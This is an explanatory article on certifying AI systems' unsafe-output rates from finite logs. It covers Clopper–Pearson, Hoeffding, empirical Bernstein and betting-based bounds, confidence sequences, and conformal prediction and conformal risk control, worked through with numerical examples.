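# Certifying the unsafe-output rate of AI systems from finite logs with conformal and PAC bounds

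## What does it mean to certify a failure rate from logs?

Certifying a failure rate means using a finite record of a system's behaviour to compute an upper limit on how often the system fails, and stating the probability that this method gives a limit that is too low. Developers and auditors of AI systems want such limits for unsafe behaviour, such as a chat assistant explaining how to run a financial scam or a coding agent deleting files it had no permission to touch. They have to work from samples because nobody can list everything a language model might write. The number of possible outputs is the size of the vocabulary raised to the power of the output's length (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026, *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*). With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 10^500 possible answers that are 100 pieces long.

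Suppose the developer of an AI assistant has a log of n = 1,000 episodes. Reviewers have read every episode and marked k = 5 as unsafe and the rest as safe, so the observed unsafe fraction k/n is 0.5%. What can the developer conclude about episodes that are not yet in the log?

An episode is whatever unit the developer counts: one response, one conversation, or one run of an agent from instruction to finish. The developer has to declare this unit before counting, because it affects the failure rate. If the 1,000 episodes are conversations of ten replies each, and each bad conversation contains one bad reply, then the same record gives a rate of 0.5% per conversation and 0.05% per reply. The developer also needs a rule for episodes that go wrong only in part. Nazeri and colleagues use a strict rule, under which an output that becomes harmful at any point still counts as harmful whatever follows.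 The developer must also decide what counts as unsafe. Zhang and Kang, in *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios*, mark a coding agent's output unsafe if the code fails to compile, throws an error or calls a forbidden interface, so their definition includes ordinary bugs as well as security breaches.

The unsafe rate R is the probability that a new episode from a stated distribution is unsafe. R cannot be observed directly. It depends on both the system and its traffic, so a figure for R means little without its distribution. Zhang and Kang let the user's task, the context and the state of the agent's tools vary from episode to episode. Nazeri and colleagues fix a single prompt and let only the model's own randomness vary, so their rate applies only to that prompt. The rate also depends on settings such as the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word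 is. With the same model and prompt, they observed no harmful outputs at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0.

### From an observed fraction to a certificate

The observed fraction is the natural estimate of R, but it does not guarantee a bound on R, because another 1,000 episodes from the same assistant could have given a different count. If R is exactly 0.5%, about 44% of possible logs of this size contain four or fewer unsafe episodes, and the fraction in any of those logs understates R. A more dangerous assistant can also produce the log in the example. If R is 0.8%, about 19% of logs contain five or fewer unsafe episodes, and if R is 1%, between 6% and 7% do. Clopper and Pearson (1934) began from this difficulty in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, observing that a single estimate is "of little use unless associated with a measure of its reliability".

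A certificate leaves room for a lucky log. It is an upper bound U, computed from the log by a rule fixed beforehand, such that

Pr(R ≤ U) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over the drawing of the log. The number δ is the permitted probability that the certificate is wrong, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. For 5 unsafe episodes in 1,000 and δ = 0.05, Clopper and Pearson's rule gives U = 1.05%, roughly twice the observed fraction. The bound sits at the rate where a log with so few unsafe episodes would turn up only 5% of the time.

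The target α is a different sort of number, since it comes from a decision about stakes and no log can supply it. It is the highest unsafe rate that the user will accept, and the usual test is whether U ≤ α. With α at 1%, the example assistant fails, even though its observed fraction is half the target. One unsafe episode fewer would have brought U down to 0.91% and the assistant would have passed. (The letters are not standard. Nazeri and colleagues write α for the permitted probability of a wrong bound, which Zhang and Kang write as δ.)

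### Reading "with 95% confidence, R is at most 1.05%"

The 95% in this sentence refers to how often the procedure gives a correct bound over repeated draws of the log. Suppose R is fixed at 0.8% and many auditors each draw their own 1,000 episodes and apply the same rule, so that U varies from log to log. An auditor who finds four or more unsafe episodes gets a U above 0.8%, which is a correct bound. An auditor who finds three or fewer gets a U of 0.77% or less, which is too low. This happens in about 4.2% of logs, slightly less than the 5% error rate the procedure allows.

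The 95% confidence level describes how often the procedure gives a true bound across repeated logs, so it is not the probability that R lies below 1.05% once the log is in and U is 1.05%. *Six textbook mistakes in data analysis* (2022) lists the mistake of reading it that way as the "fundamental confidence fallacy". Suppose a developer builds many assistants, all with an unsafe rate of 1.2%. About 2% of their logs will resemble the one in hand, with five or fewer unsafe episodes, and every certificate from those logs will be false, even though the procedure errs less than 5% of the time across all the logs. To attach a probability to R after seeing the log, an auditor needs a prior, meaning a view of which rates were plausible beforehand, and the right tool is then a Bayesian credible interval.

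Shafer and Vovk (2007) make the same point with a bet in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, under the heading "Confidence says less than probability". Before any data arrive, a person who trusts the assumptions can safely offer odds of 19 to 1 that a 95% procedure will turn out right. After seeing the data, the same person may want to withdraw the offer. The guarantee alone also doesn't make a procedure sensible. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, notes that a procedure could satisfy the definition while occasionally issuing intervals that are almost certainly wrong. For instance, an auditor could ignore the log, roll a twenty-sided die, and report U = 0 on a one and U = 100% on anything else. This would be a valid 95% certificate, but it would be worthless because the reported bound has nothing to do with the system's outputs.

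Not everyone accepts the strict reading, which goes back to Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s. On that reading, a finished interval either covers the truth or does not, and nothing more can be said about its coverage. *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)* (2026) objects that applying this rule consistently would cause trouble for ordinary probability calculations elsewhere in statistics. It proposes that one may still quote the 95% afterwards if one regards the interval as one of the many that the procedure could have produced. *Confidence as Forecast* (2026) separates whether this interval covers, which is yes or no, from the design's guarantee, which is 95%, and from a forecast of coverage given what the statistician knows. The disagreement probably changes little for an auditor. On either view, the 95% comes from the design, and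 other knowledge about the assistant can overturn it for the log in hand.

U is an upper bound on the unsafe rate, so a U of 1.05% does not mean that the assistant is safe with probability 98.95%. Whether the assistant is safe enough for a use is a judgement about what rate and kind of harm that use can tolerate, and yes-or-no labels don't record how severe each failure was. U also doesn't guarantee that any particular output is safe. An assistant with an unsafe rate of exactly 1.05% that runs 100,000 episodes a day produces about 1,050 unsafe episodes daily, which is consistent with the certificate.

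### Independent and exchangeable episodes

These calculations depend on how the log was collected. The binomial arithmetic above relies on the episodes being independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), like tosses of one coin. This means that each episode is drawn separately from the same distribution, so knowing one episode's label gives no information about the next one's. A log comes close to meeting this condition when the developer picks each episode at random from a very large body of traffic.

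Exchangeability is a weaker condition, which holds when every ordering of the episodes is equally probable. Shafer and Vovk illustrate the difference between the two conditions with pairs of coin tosses, and their numbers can also serve as (very high) unsafe rates for a pair of episodes. In the first case, a version of an assistant that has an unsafe rate of 10% handles both episodes. In the second, a server picks once, at random, between that version and a broken one with an unsafe rate of 90%, and the chosen version handles both.

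| | Both safe | Safe, then unsafe | Unsafe, then safe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One version | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| One of two versions, picked once | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

Both rows are exchangeable, because "safe, then unsafe" has the same probability as "unsafe, then safe". Only the first row has independent episodes. In the second row, each episode is unsafe with probability 0.5, but if the first episode was unsafe, the second is unsafe with probability 0.82, because the server has very likely picked the broken version.

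A certificate can still be valid when the log comes from such a mixture. De Finetti's theorem, which Shafer and Vovk cite, shows that an exchangeable sequence that could go on forever is always a mixture of i.i.d. sequences. Once the server has picked a version, the episodes are i.i.d., and a certificate from the log is valid for that version. The certificate does not bound the failure rate averaged over both versions, which matters if the server may pick again tomorrow.

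Episodes drawn without replacement from a finite pool are also exchangeable, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives this as a basic case. Suppose two episodes are drawn from a pool of ten, one of which is unsafe. Before either is inspected, each has a one in ten chance of being the unsafe one. If the first is unsafe, the second cannot be, and if the first is safe, the chance for the second rises to one in nine. The draws are still exchangeable because every order is equally likely. A log is not exchangeable if the developer changed the model halfway through and this made unsafe episodes more common in the later half.

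### Two lines of work

The certificate defined above comes from the older of two traditions. Clopper and Pearson considered a sample of n individuals, x of whom have some characteristic, and gave limits for the proportion in the whole population. They meant the limits to be right "in repeated samples" in a specified percentage of cases, and they supplied charts for finding the limits and choosing a sample size. Statisticians call the interval exact because its coverage never drops below the stated level. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) reports that some regulators insist on exact intervals for that reason.

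Half a century later, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant reached a guarantee of the same form. In *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), he studied which concepts a machine can learn from examples in a reasonable number of steps. *A theory of the learnable* (2018), a commentary with the same title, explains that the machine succeeds if, with high probability over the examples, it arrives at a program that is almost always right. Hence the name "probably approximately correct", or PAC. In a certificate, "approximately correct" corresponds to the bound on the rate and "probably" to 1 − δ, which is why Nazeri and colleagues can call Clopper and Pearson's intervals PAC bounds. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) studies language models that oversee safety. It compares several bounds from a branch of PAC theory that covers models fitted to the same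 data used to compute the bound, and finds that the choice of formula alone measurably affects how tight the certificate is.

Conformal prediction, the other tradition, began as a way to say how far to trust a single prediction. An early paper, *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 1998), attached an "incertitude" to each prediction. It explained that a prediction with an incertitude of 0.05 fails only if something happens that is as unlikely as a £1 ticket winning £20 in a fair lottery. The paper tested the method on handwritten digits from US mail, telling 2s from 7s after 800 training examples. The method made 5 errors on 100 test digits and left one undecided, while an ordinary support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, made 1 error. The new method's contribution was the measure of confidence, which the paper then attached to the support vector machine's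 predictions.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) dates the framework to 1996–1999 and credits Craig Saunders as a fourth founder. A version that needs less computation because it sets some data aside for calibration followed in 2002, and Glenn Shafer coined the name in December 2003. Conformal methods assume only that the data are exchangeable. However, their basic guarantee is about the next case, averaged over both the log and that case, and does not bound the failure rate R.

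### Measuring, setting a threshold, monitoring

People use this mathematics for three jobs. One is measuring a rate, as in the running example, where the assistant and the log are fixed and the developer wants U.

If the failure rate is too high, a developer may want to change the system until the rate is acceptable, typically by giving each output a risk score and withholding those above some threshold t. The failure rate then depends on t, and the task is to find a t for which the bound on R(t) stays under α. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) does something similar for a language model that judges other models' outputs, using a Clopper–Pearson bound on its failure rate at a given threshold. The same approach can be used to choose among whole configurations. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) takes N candidate prompts for a filter that screens out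 attacks, bounds the rate at which each prompt misses an attack, and then looks for the most useful prompt among those that pass. If a developer issues 20 certificates at δ = 0.05, one of them may well be false, and it could easily be the one for the candidate that looks best. The paper therefore corrects its bounds for the number of prompts tried.

Monitoring means following the rate while the system runs. The log keeps growing, the traffic may drift, and the auditor looks again every day, but the δ in an ordinary certificate covers only one look at one log. An auditor who recomputed the 1.05% certificate each morning, and stopped on the first morning that U fell below α, would therefore have no 95% guarantee. Zhang and Kang recompute a figure from a sliding window of the latest 100 records and smooth it over time, so that it rises when recent behaviour gets worse. They describe the resulting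 bounds as approximate. Angelopoulos and Bates point to other methods that monitor a stream of data for changes that raise the risk.

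## How does a count of failures become an upper bound?

The binomial distribution connects the count of unsafe episodes in a log to the unsafe rate R. If the n episodes are i.i.d., the probability that k or fewer of them are unsafe is

F(k; R) = Σ C(n, i) R^i (1 − R)^(n−i), summed over i = 0, 1, …, k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i episodes are unsafe. This probability falls as R rises, because a more dangerous assistant is less likely to produce so clean a log. Clopper and Pearson's upper bound is the rate U at which it has fallen to δ:

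F(k; U) = δ.

With 5 unsafe episodes in 1,000 and δ = 0.05, solving this equation gives the 1.05% of the running example. Statisticians call this inverting a test, because the auditor in effect tests every possible value of R against the log and reports the highest one the test does not reject. U has no simple formula when k is above zero, but statistical software can compute it as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

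The rule errs with probability at most δ. If the true rate is R, and c is the largest count for which F(c; R) is below δ, then the bound is too low exactly when the log contains c or fewer unsafe episodes. The probability of that is F(c; R), which is below δ. In the earlier example, with R at 0.8% and δ at 5%, c is three, and the auditors erred in 4.2% of logs. The error rate falls short of 5% because counts are whole numbers, and raising c to four would increase F to about 10%.

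The bound here assigns all of δ to the upper side because a certificate has no lower limit. Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided interval, which allows δ/2 for each end. At the same nominal 95% confidence level, the upper end of that interval for five failures in 1,000 is 1.16%, so comparing two certificates requires knowing which version each one uses.

### A log with no failures

When k = 0, only one term of the sum is left. The equation becomes (1 − U)^n = δ, and so

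U = 1 − δ^(1/n).

For 1,000 clean episodes and δ = 0.05, U is 0.299%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so U is close to 3/n. This approximation is called the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand made it familiar to doctors in 1983 in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" The medical literature had discussed it by 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who report series of more than 30 operations without complications. At n = 30, the rule gives 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%.

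Hanley and Lippman-Hand give the example of a new contrast agent for X-rays. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one had such a reaction. The upper bound on the new agent's risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. So 167 patients are far too few to show that the new agent is as safe.

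Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell this example and object that the bound ignores what people already knew. They start from a prior centred on the old agent's risk and get a 95% upper limit of 0.11% after the 167 patients. But their calculations also show that the limit depends heavily on the prior. A uniform prior reproduces the 1.8% bound, while other priors that statisticians regard as uninformative give limits arbitrarily close to zero. An auditor who has to convince a sceptical regulator will probably prefer a figure that doesn't depend on the choice of prior.

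Their other objection is harder to answer. A newborn was the first to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound of 3/13,000 as the test's false-positive rate gives a 1.8% probability that the child has the disorder. Using the average rate from their own prior and the data gives 5.3%. A cautiously high false-positive rate therefore makes the disorder look less likely than it is. A developer would make the same mistake by using U as a safety monitor's false-alarm rate to work out how many of its alarms are genuine. U can be compared with a target, but it is a poor estimate of R.

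### When the loss is graded

When failures vary in severity, reviewers may want to give each episode a loss r from 0 to 1 instead of a yes-or-no label. For example, a model that extracts twenty fields from a contract and gets one wrong does less harm than one that gets them all wrong. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses such losses for language models that extract names or fill in structured records. R is then the expected loss of a new episode, which equals the unsafe rate when every r is 0 or 1.

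A sum of graded losses does not follow the binomial distribution, so the Clopper–Pearson rule no longer applies directly. Hoeffding's bound does apply. It requires only that the losses be independent, share the same expected value and lie between 0 and 1. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, set out the argument behind it. For any positive number λ, the quantity exp(λ(R − r) − λ²/8) has an expected value of at most 1. Its product over n independent episodes has the same property, and a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms and writing r̄ for the average loss in the log gives

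R ≤ r̄ + ln(1/δ)/(nλ) + λ/8

with probability at least 1 − δ. The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(8 ln(1/δ)/n), and there it becomes

U = r̄ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The margin that Hoeffding's bound adds to the average is the same for every log of a given length. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, give a bound that also uses the spread of the losses. With V for the sample variance, it is

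U = r̄ + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

The losses must again be independent and lie between 0 and 1. The logarithm contains a 2 because the proof divides δ between two possible failures, one in estimating the variance and one in estimating the mean, as the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains.

The table gives all three bounds for n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. In the last row, 50 episodes have a loss of 0.1 and the other 950 have none, so the average loss is the same as in the log with five outright failures.

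| Log of 1,000 episodes | Average loss | Clopper–Pearson | Empirical Bernstein | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | 0 | 0.30% | 0.86% | 3.87% |
| Five failures | 0.5% | 1.05% | 1.97% | 4.37% |
| Fifty losses of 0.1 | 0.5% | 6.3%, after rounding each loss up to 1 | 1.55% | 4.37% |

Hoeffding's figures are large because the term λ²/8 allows for the greatest variance that a loss between 0 and 1 can have, which is 0.25 and occurs when half the episodes fail completely and the rest don't fail at all. An assistant that fails in 0.5% of episodes has a variance of about 0.005, a fiftieth of that. Hoeffding's margin also shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so a developer using it would need about 166,000 clean episodes to reach the 0.3% bound that Clopper and Pearson's rule gives after 1,000.

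With no failures, V is zero and only the last term of the empirical Bernstein bound is left. That term shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as the Clopper–Pearson bound does, but it is 8.6/n, compared with 3/n for the rule of three. It is larger because the variance has to be estimated from the log, and a log without failures has a sample variance of zero even if the assistant sometimes fails. At n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's bound is tighter than the empirical Bernstein bound once more than about 14% of episodes are unsafe.

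Among losses with the same average, those that are all 0 or 1 vary the most, which is why variance matters so much for graded losses. On one of Kotte's tasks, filling in structured records, the average loss was 3.3% and the variance was 0.007, whereas yes-or-no labels with that average would have had a variance of 0.032. The auditor could instead round every loss above zero up to 1 and apply Clopper and Pearson's rule. That is valid, but in the last row of the table it would count fifty small faults as complete failures.

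Waudby-Smith and Ramdas point out that Hoeffding's original paper also contains a sharper inequality, which replaces λ²/8 with the exact value for a yes-or-no loss. It gives 0.30% for the clean log, the same as Clopper and Pearson's rule, and 1.26% for the log with five failures. It also holds for graded losses, but it allows for as much variation as yes-or-no losses have, so it still gives 1.26% for fifty losses of 0.1.

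### Looking more than once

Each of these bounds applies to a log whose length the auditor fixed in advance. Suppose instead that the target α is 1% and the auditor recomputes the Clopper–Pearson bound after every episode, intending to stop as soon as U drops below 1%. With no failures, U first drops below 1% at episode 299. With one, two, three or four failures, it does so at episode 473, 628, 773 or 913, respectively.

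Suppose the assistant's true rate is exactly 1%, so any certificate with U below 1% is false. The auditor has a 5.0% chance of seeing no failures in the first 299 episodes and issuing a false certificate. Otherwise, the auditor can check again at episode 473, which adds 2.6 percentage points to that probability, and the later checks add 1.8, 1.4 and 1.1. By episode 1,000, the probability of a false certificate is about 12%, compared with about 3% for an auditor who planned a single look at episode 1,000. If the log could grow forever, the auditor who keeps looking would be certain to issue a false certificate eventually.

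Simulations in other fields show the same effect. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated studies of two groups with no real difference between them and applied an ordinary 5% test 100 times as the data came in. The test found a difference at least once in 37.6% of the studies. Checking whether results are significant before deciding whether to collect more data is also common. In a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists cited in *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), 56% admitted to doing this.

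The recipient of a certificate may be unable to tell from the log how the auditor decided when to stop. A log of 473 episodes with one failure looks the same whether the auditor chose 473 beforehand or stopped there because the bound had just become good enough. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) makes the same point about experiments in general, that one has to know the protocol for collecting the data. One simple fix is to declare the number of looks in advance and divide δ among them. Splitting δ = 5% evenly over ten looks raises the bound for 1,000 clean episodes from 0.30% to 0.53%. The auditor must then keep to the ten looks.

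### Betting against the target

Another method lets the auditor look after every episode without a schedule. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each episode, places a bet that pays off if the loss is below α. An episode with loss r then multiplies the wealth by

1 + κ(α − r),

where κ is the size of the bet. The auditor may change κ from one episode to the next but has to choose it before seeing r. A safe episode multiplies the wealth by 1 + κα, which is a small gain, and a completely unsafe one multiplies it by 1 − κ(1 − α), which is a large loss. The wealth cannot become negative as long as κ is between 0 and 1/(1 − α).

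Suppose that R is at least α, so that the assistant does not deserve a certificate. Whatever has happened so far, the expected value of the next multiplier is 1 + κ(α − R), which is at most 1. The auditor's wealth is then a nonnegative supermartingale, a quantity that never falls below zero and that no betting strategy can make grow on average. Ville's inequality, named after the mathematician Jean Ville, limits how often such a quantity gets lucky:

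Pr(the wealth ever reaches 1/δ) ≤ δ.

To see why, suppose the auditor stops as soon as their wealth reaches 1/δ. If this happens with probability p, those cases alone contribute at least p/δ to the expected wealth. Expected wealth cannot exceed its starting value of 1, so p is at most δ.

With δ = 0.05, the auditor can stop and certify that R is below α once the wealth reaches the threshold of 20. Earlier checks don't invalidate the certificate, because the inequality bounds the probability that the wealth ever reaches the threshold if R is at least α. The argument also works when episodes are not identically distributed, provided that each episode's expected loss, given the earlier ones, is at least α whenever the certificate would be false.

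The largest permitted bet, κ = 1/(1 − α), shows how this test relates to Clopper and Pearson's rule. A safe episode then multiplies the wealth by 1 + α/(1 − α), which equals 1/(1 − α). After n safe episodes the wealth is (1 − α)^(−n), and it has reached 1/δ exactly when

(1 − α)^n ≤ δ, or equivalently α ≥ 1 − δ^(1/n).

The right-hand side is the Clopper–Pearson bound for a log without failures, so the two methods certify at the same episode, which is episode 299 when α is 1%. But an unsafe episode multiplies the wealth by 1 − (1 − α)/(1 − α), which is zero, and the wealth stays at zero however many safe episodes follow. In the example of the impatient auditor, this bet therefore gives a 5.0% chance of certifying wrongly at episode 299 and no chance of doing so later.

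With smaller bets, the wealth grows more slowly, but a failure doesn't reduce it to zero. With half the largest bet and α at 1%, each safe episode adds about 0.5% to the wealth and each failure halves it, so the auditor needs about 138 safe episodes to make up for one failure. Making up for a loss of 0.1 takes only about nine. The next table gives the number of episodes, including failures, that an auditor needs to certify that R is below 1% at δ = 0.05.

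| Failures in the log | Clopper–Pearson, one planned look | Largest bet | Three quarters of the largest bet | Half the largest bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 299 | 397 | 595 |
| 1 | 473 | never | 582 | 734 |
| 2 | 628 | never | 767 | 872 |
| 5 | 1,049 | never | 1,321 | 1,288 |

The best bet size depends on the rate the auditor is trying to learn. For yes-or-no losses, wealth grows fastest in the long run when the auditor bets a fraction 1 − R/α of the maximum, where R is the assistant's true rate and α is the target. If R is half of α, the best bet is half the maximum. With the best bet, a safe episode multiplies the wealth by (1 − R)/(1 − α) and an unsafe one by R/α, so the wealth is the likelihood ratio that Abraham Wald used in his sequential tests in the 1940s. Even with this bet, a typical log needs about 1,900 episodes to reach a wealth of 20 when R is 0.5% and α is 1%.

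Since R is unknown, practical methods adjust the bet as the log grows. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas set it from the average and variance of the losses seen so far, and suggest capping it at half or three quarters of the maximum. Kotte never lets κ go above 0.5. A poor choice of bet delays the certificate but doesn't make it invalid.

### Bounds that hold at every look

The betting test answers yes or no for a single target. To get a figure for U, the auditor plays the same game against every possible rate at once, using the same log, and reports the highest rate whose game has not yet reached 1/δ. Writing U_t for the bound after t episodes, the guarantee is

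Pr(R ≤ U_t for every t) ≥ 1 − δ.

A series of upper bounds U_t is a confidence sequence if, with probability at least 1 − δ, R ≤ U_t for every t at once. An ordinary certificate guarantees only that R ≤ U_t with probability at least 1 − δ for each t separately. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that the only difference is that "for every t" is inside the probability statement. An auditor with a confidence sequence may therefore keep the lowest U_t found so far, even if later failures raise the current one, provided that R has not changed.

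The idea goes back at least to Darling and Robbins in 1967. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, developed versions that need no planned sample size or stopping rule, and whose width still shrinks towards zero. One of their sequences stayed less than twice as wide as the usual large-sample interval for a fixed n, over five orders of magnitude in sample size. The difference can stay this small because the extra width may grow as slowly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the sample size t. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas note that this quantity is only about 5.2 when t is 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the universe.

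For the logs of 1,000 episodes in the first table, betting half the maximum throughout gives a U of 0.60% with no failures and 1.29% with five. Clopper and Pearson's rule gives 0.30% and 1.05%, but is valid only if the auditor looks once. Both betting figures are below the empirical Bernstein bounds, which also allow only one look. For the log with fifty losses of 0.1, the same bets give 1.11%, compared with 1.55% from empirical Bernstein. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) treats the Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals as special cases of betting. These intervals are somewhat looser because their multipliers have an expected value below 1 even when the auditor is testing the true rate, whereas the multiplier used here, 1 + κ(α − r), then has an expected value of exactly 1.

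Kotte compared the three approaches on real language-model outputs, using 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target. The aim was to certify a rule for which outputs to withhold, which also requires choosing a threshold. At strict targets, Hoeffding's bound certified 51 combinations, empirical Bernstein 72 and betting 80. The gap between the first two is probably slightly overstated, because Kotte's version of Hoeffding's bound uses ln(2/δ) where ln(1/δ) would do. Betting certified the most combinations even though it was held to a stricter test. When bets change along the way, the final wealth depends on the order of the episodes, so Kotte ran each test in 22 orders and counted only the lowest result.

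## What does conformal prediction guarantee, and is it a bound on the failure rate?

The bounds in the previous section limit R, the rate of failure over all future episodes, whereas conformal prediction limits a score for the next episode only. Both come with a "95%", so they are easy to confuse.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction*, a survey, describe split conformal prediction, the version that sets data aside for calibration, as one of the most common. Suppose that a coding agent sometimes causes damage, and that reviewers estimate the repair cost of every run. The repair cost can serve as the conformal score, a number that is larger when an episode is worse. The developer then does the following:

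1. Fix the scoring rule without looking at the calibration set.
2. Score the n calibration episodes and sort the scores.
3. Take the k-th smallest score as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Report that the next episode's score will be at most q, with probability at least 1−α.

With n = 99 and α = 5%, k is 95. If the 95th smallest repair cost is $40, the developer reports that, with probability at least 95%, the next run will cost at most $40 to repair. For a classifier, the score measures how badly a candidate label fits the input. The classifier outputs every label that scores at or below the threshold q, and this set contains the true label with probability at least 1−α.

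The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. If the n calibration episodes and the next one are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the next score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n+1. It is at most q exactly when it is among the k smallest of the n+1 scores. The probability of that is k/(n+1), which is at least 1−α because of how the developer chose k. Ties can only raise this probability. Without ties, it exceeds 1−α by at most 1/(n+1).

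The rule uses n+1 because the new episode is ranked along with the n calibration runs. With 100 calibration runs, using n instead would select the 95th smallest score, and the next score would fall at or below it with probability 95/101, or 94.1%. The correct rule selects the 96th, which raises the probability to 95.05%. With fewer than 19 runs, k is larger than n and the rule sets q to infinity, because even with 18 runs the next score would fall at or below the largest with probability only 18/19, or 94.7%.

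The guarantee holds even if the scores measure risk poorly, although q may then be too high to be useful. But it can fail after some kinds of tuning, such as when a developer tries two scoring rules on the calibration set and keeps the one that looks better.

### What changes from one log to the next

For a given calibration set, q is fixed, and future episodes exceed it at a fixed rate that depends on which episodes are in the set. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues gives the distribution of this rate for i.i.d. episodes. Only ranks matter, so one can treat continuous scores as uniform between 0 and 1, and the k-th smallest of n uniform numbers has a beta distribution. The rate of exceeding q therefore follows a beta distribution with parameters n+1−k and k.

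For 99 calibration runs and α = 5%, the rate at which future runs exceed the threshold varies across calibration sets according to a beta distribution with parameters 5 and 95. Its mean is 5%, as guaranteed, and its standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points. The rate is above 5% for about 44% of calibration sets and above 9.0% for one set in twenty.

Statisticians call the basic guarantee marginal because it averages over the log as well as the next episode. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the guarantee controls only the mean of the beta distribution, while the tail determines how often a developer draws a bad calibration set. The textbook also covers full conformal prediction, which uses the same data for fitting and calibration. For this method, it constructs a contrived score for which the marginal guarantee holds even though, with probability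 close to α, the log leads to prediction sets that miss every future case.

A developer who wants a PAC guarantee can use a larger calibration score as the threshold. With 99 runs, using the 98th smallest score instead of the 95th reduces the chance of an exceedance rate above 5% from 44% to 3.9%. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) describes both versions. The standard correction keeps the error rate below α on average over calibration sets of size n, and a larger correction, which depends on δ, keeps it below α with probability at least 1−δ. The PAC version also requires i.i.d. episodes, while the marginal guarantee requires only exchangeable ones.

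### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method from scores to losses. The developer has a setting λ that makes the system stricter as it increases, such as the sensitivity of a filter on an assistant's outputs. L(λ) is the loss of an episode at that setting. For the filter, it could be 1 if an unsafe output gets through and 0 otherwise. The loss must never exceed a known number B and must never rise as λ increases, and at the strictest setting it must be at most α. (There is also a technical condition on jumps in the loss.) Writing R̂(λ) for the average loss over the n calibration episodes, the rule picks the least strict λ for which

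(n/(n+1))·R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α.

In effect, the developer adds one imaginary episode with the worst possible loss to the log and requires the average of all n+1 losses to be at most α. This guarantees that the expected loss of the next episode is at most α, where the expectation is again over both the log and that episode.

To see why, suppose a developer could also see the next episode's losses and chose the least strict setting, λ*, at which the average of the n+1 real losses is at most α. This choice doesn't depend on the order of the episodes. Given the n+1 episodes but not their order, the next episode is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at λ* is their average, which is at most α. The actual rule uses B in place of the unseen loss. Since B is at least as large as that loss, the rule picks λ* or a stricter setting, which cannot increase the loss.

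If the loss is 1 when an episode's score exceeds λ and 0 otherwise, this rule picks the same threshold as split conformal prediction. The more general version is useful for graded losses, such as the share of a tumour's pixels that an image model misses.

The term B/(n+1) limits how low the target can be. Even if every calibration loss is zero, the left-hand side of the rule equals B/(n+1), so with yes-or-no losses a log of 99 episodes cannot support a target below 1%, and a target of 0.1% needs at least 999 episodes. If the target is below this limit, the rule falls back on the strictest setting, and the guarantee depends entirely on the assumption that this setting has a loss of at most α. The assumption is true by construction if the strictest setting withholds every output, but if it is only the most cautious configuration of a model, the log does not show that it is safe enough.

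The guarantee also requires that the loss never rise as the filter gets stricter. This could fail if a stricter filter sends more outputs back to be rewritten and some rewrites are worse than the originals. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for losses that go up and down, the rule's expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. To fix this, they replace each loss with the worst one at that setting or any stricter one, which is valid but can be very conservative. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves that when the developer chooses among m settings, the expected loss exceeds α by an amount of order √(ln m/n). For 100 settings and 1,000 episodes, this is about 6.8 percentage points before any constant factor, which is too much for a target of 1%.

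### Four failures in 99 episodes

Suppose the target is 5% and a log of 99 episodes contains four unsafe ones. The log passes conformal risk control, because 4/100 + 1/100 is exactly 5%. The 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the unsafe rate for the same log is 9.0%.

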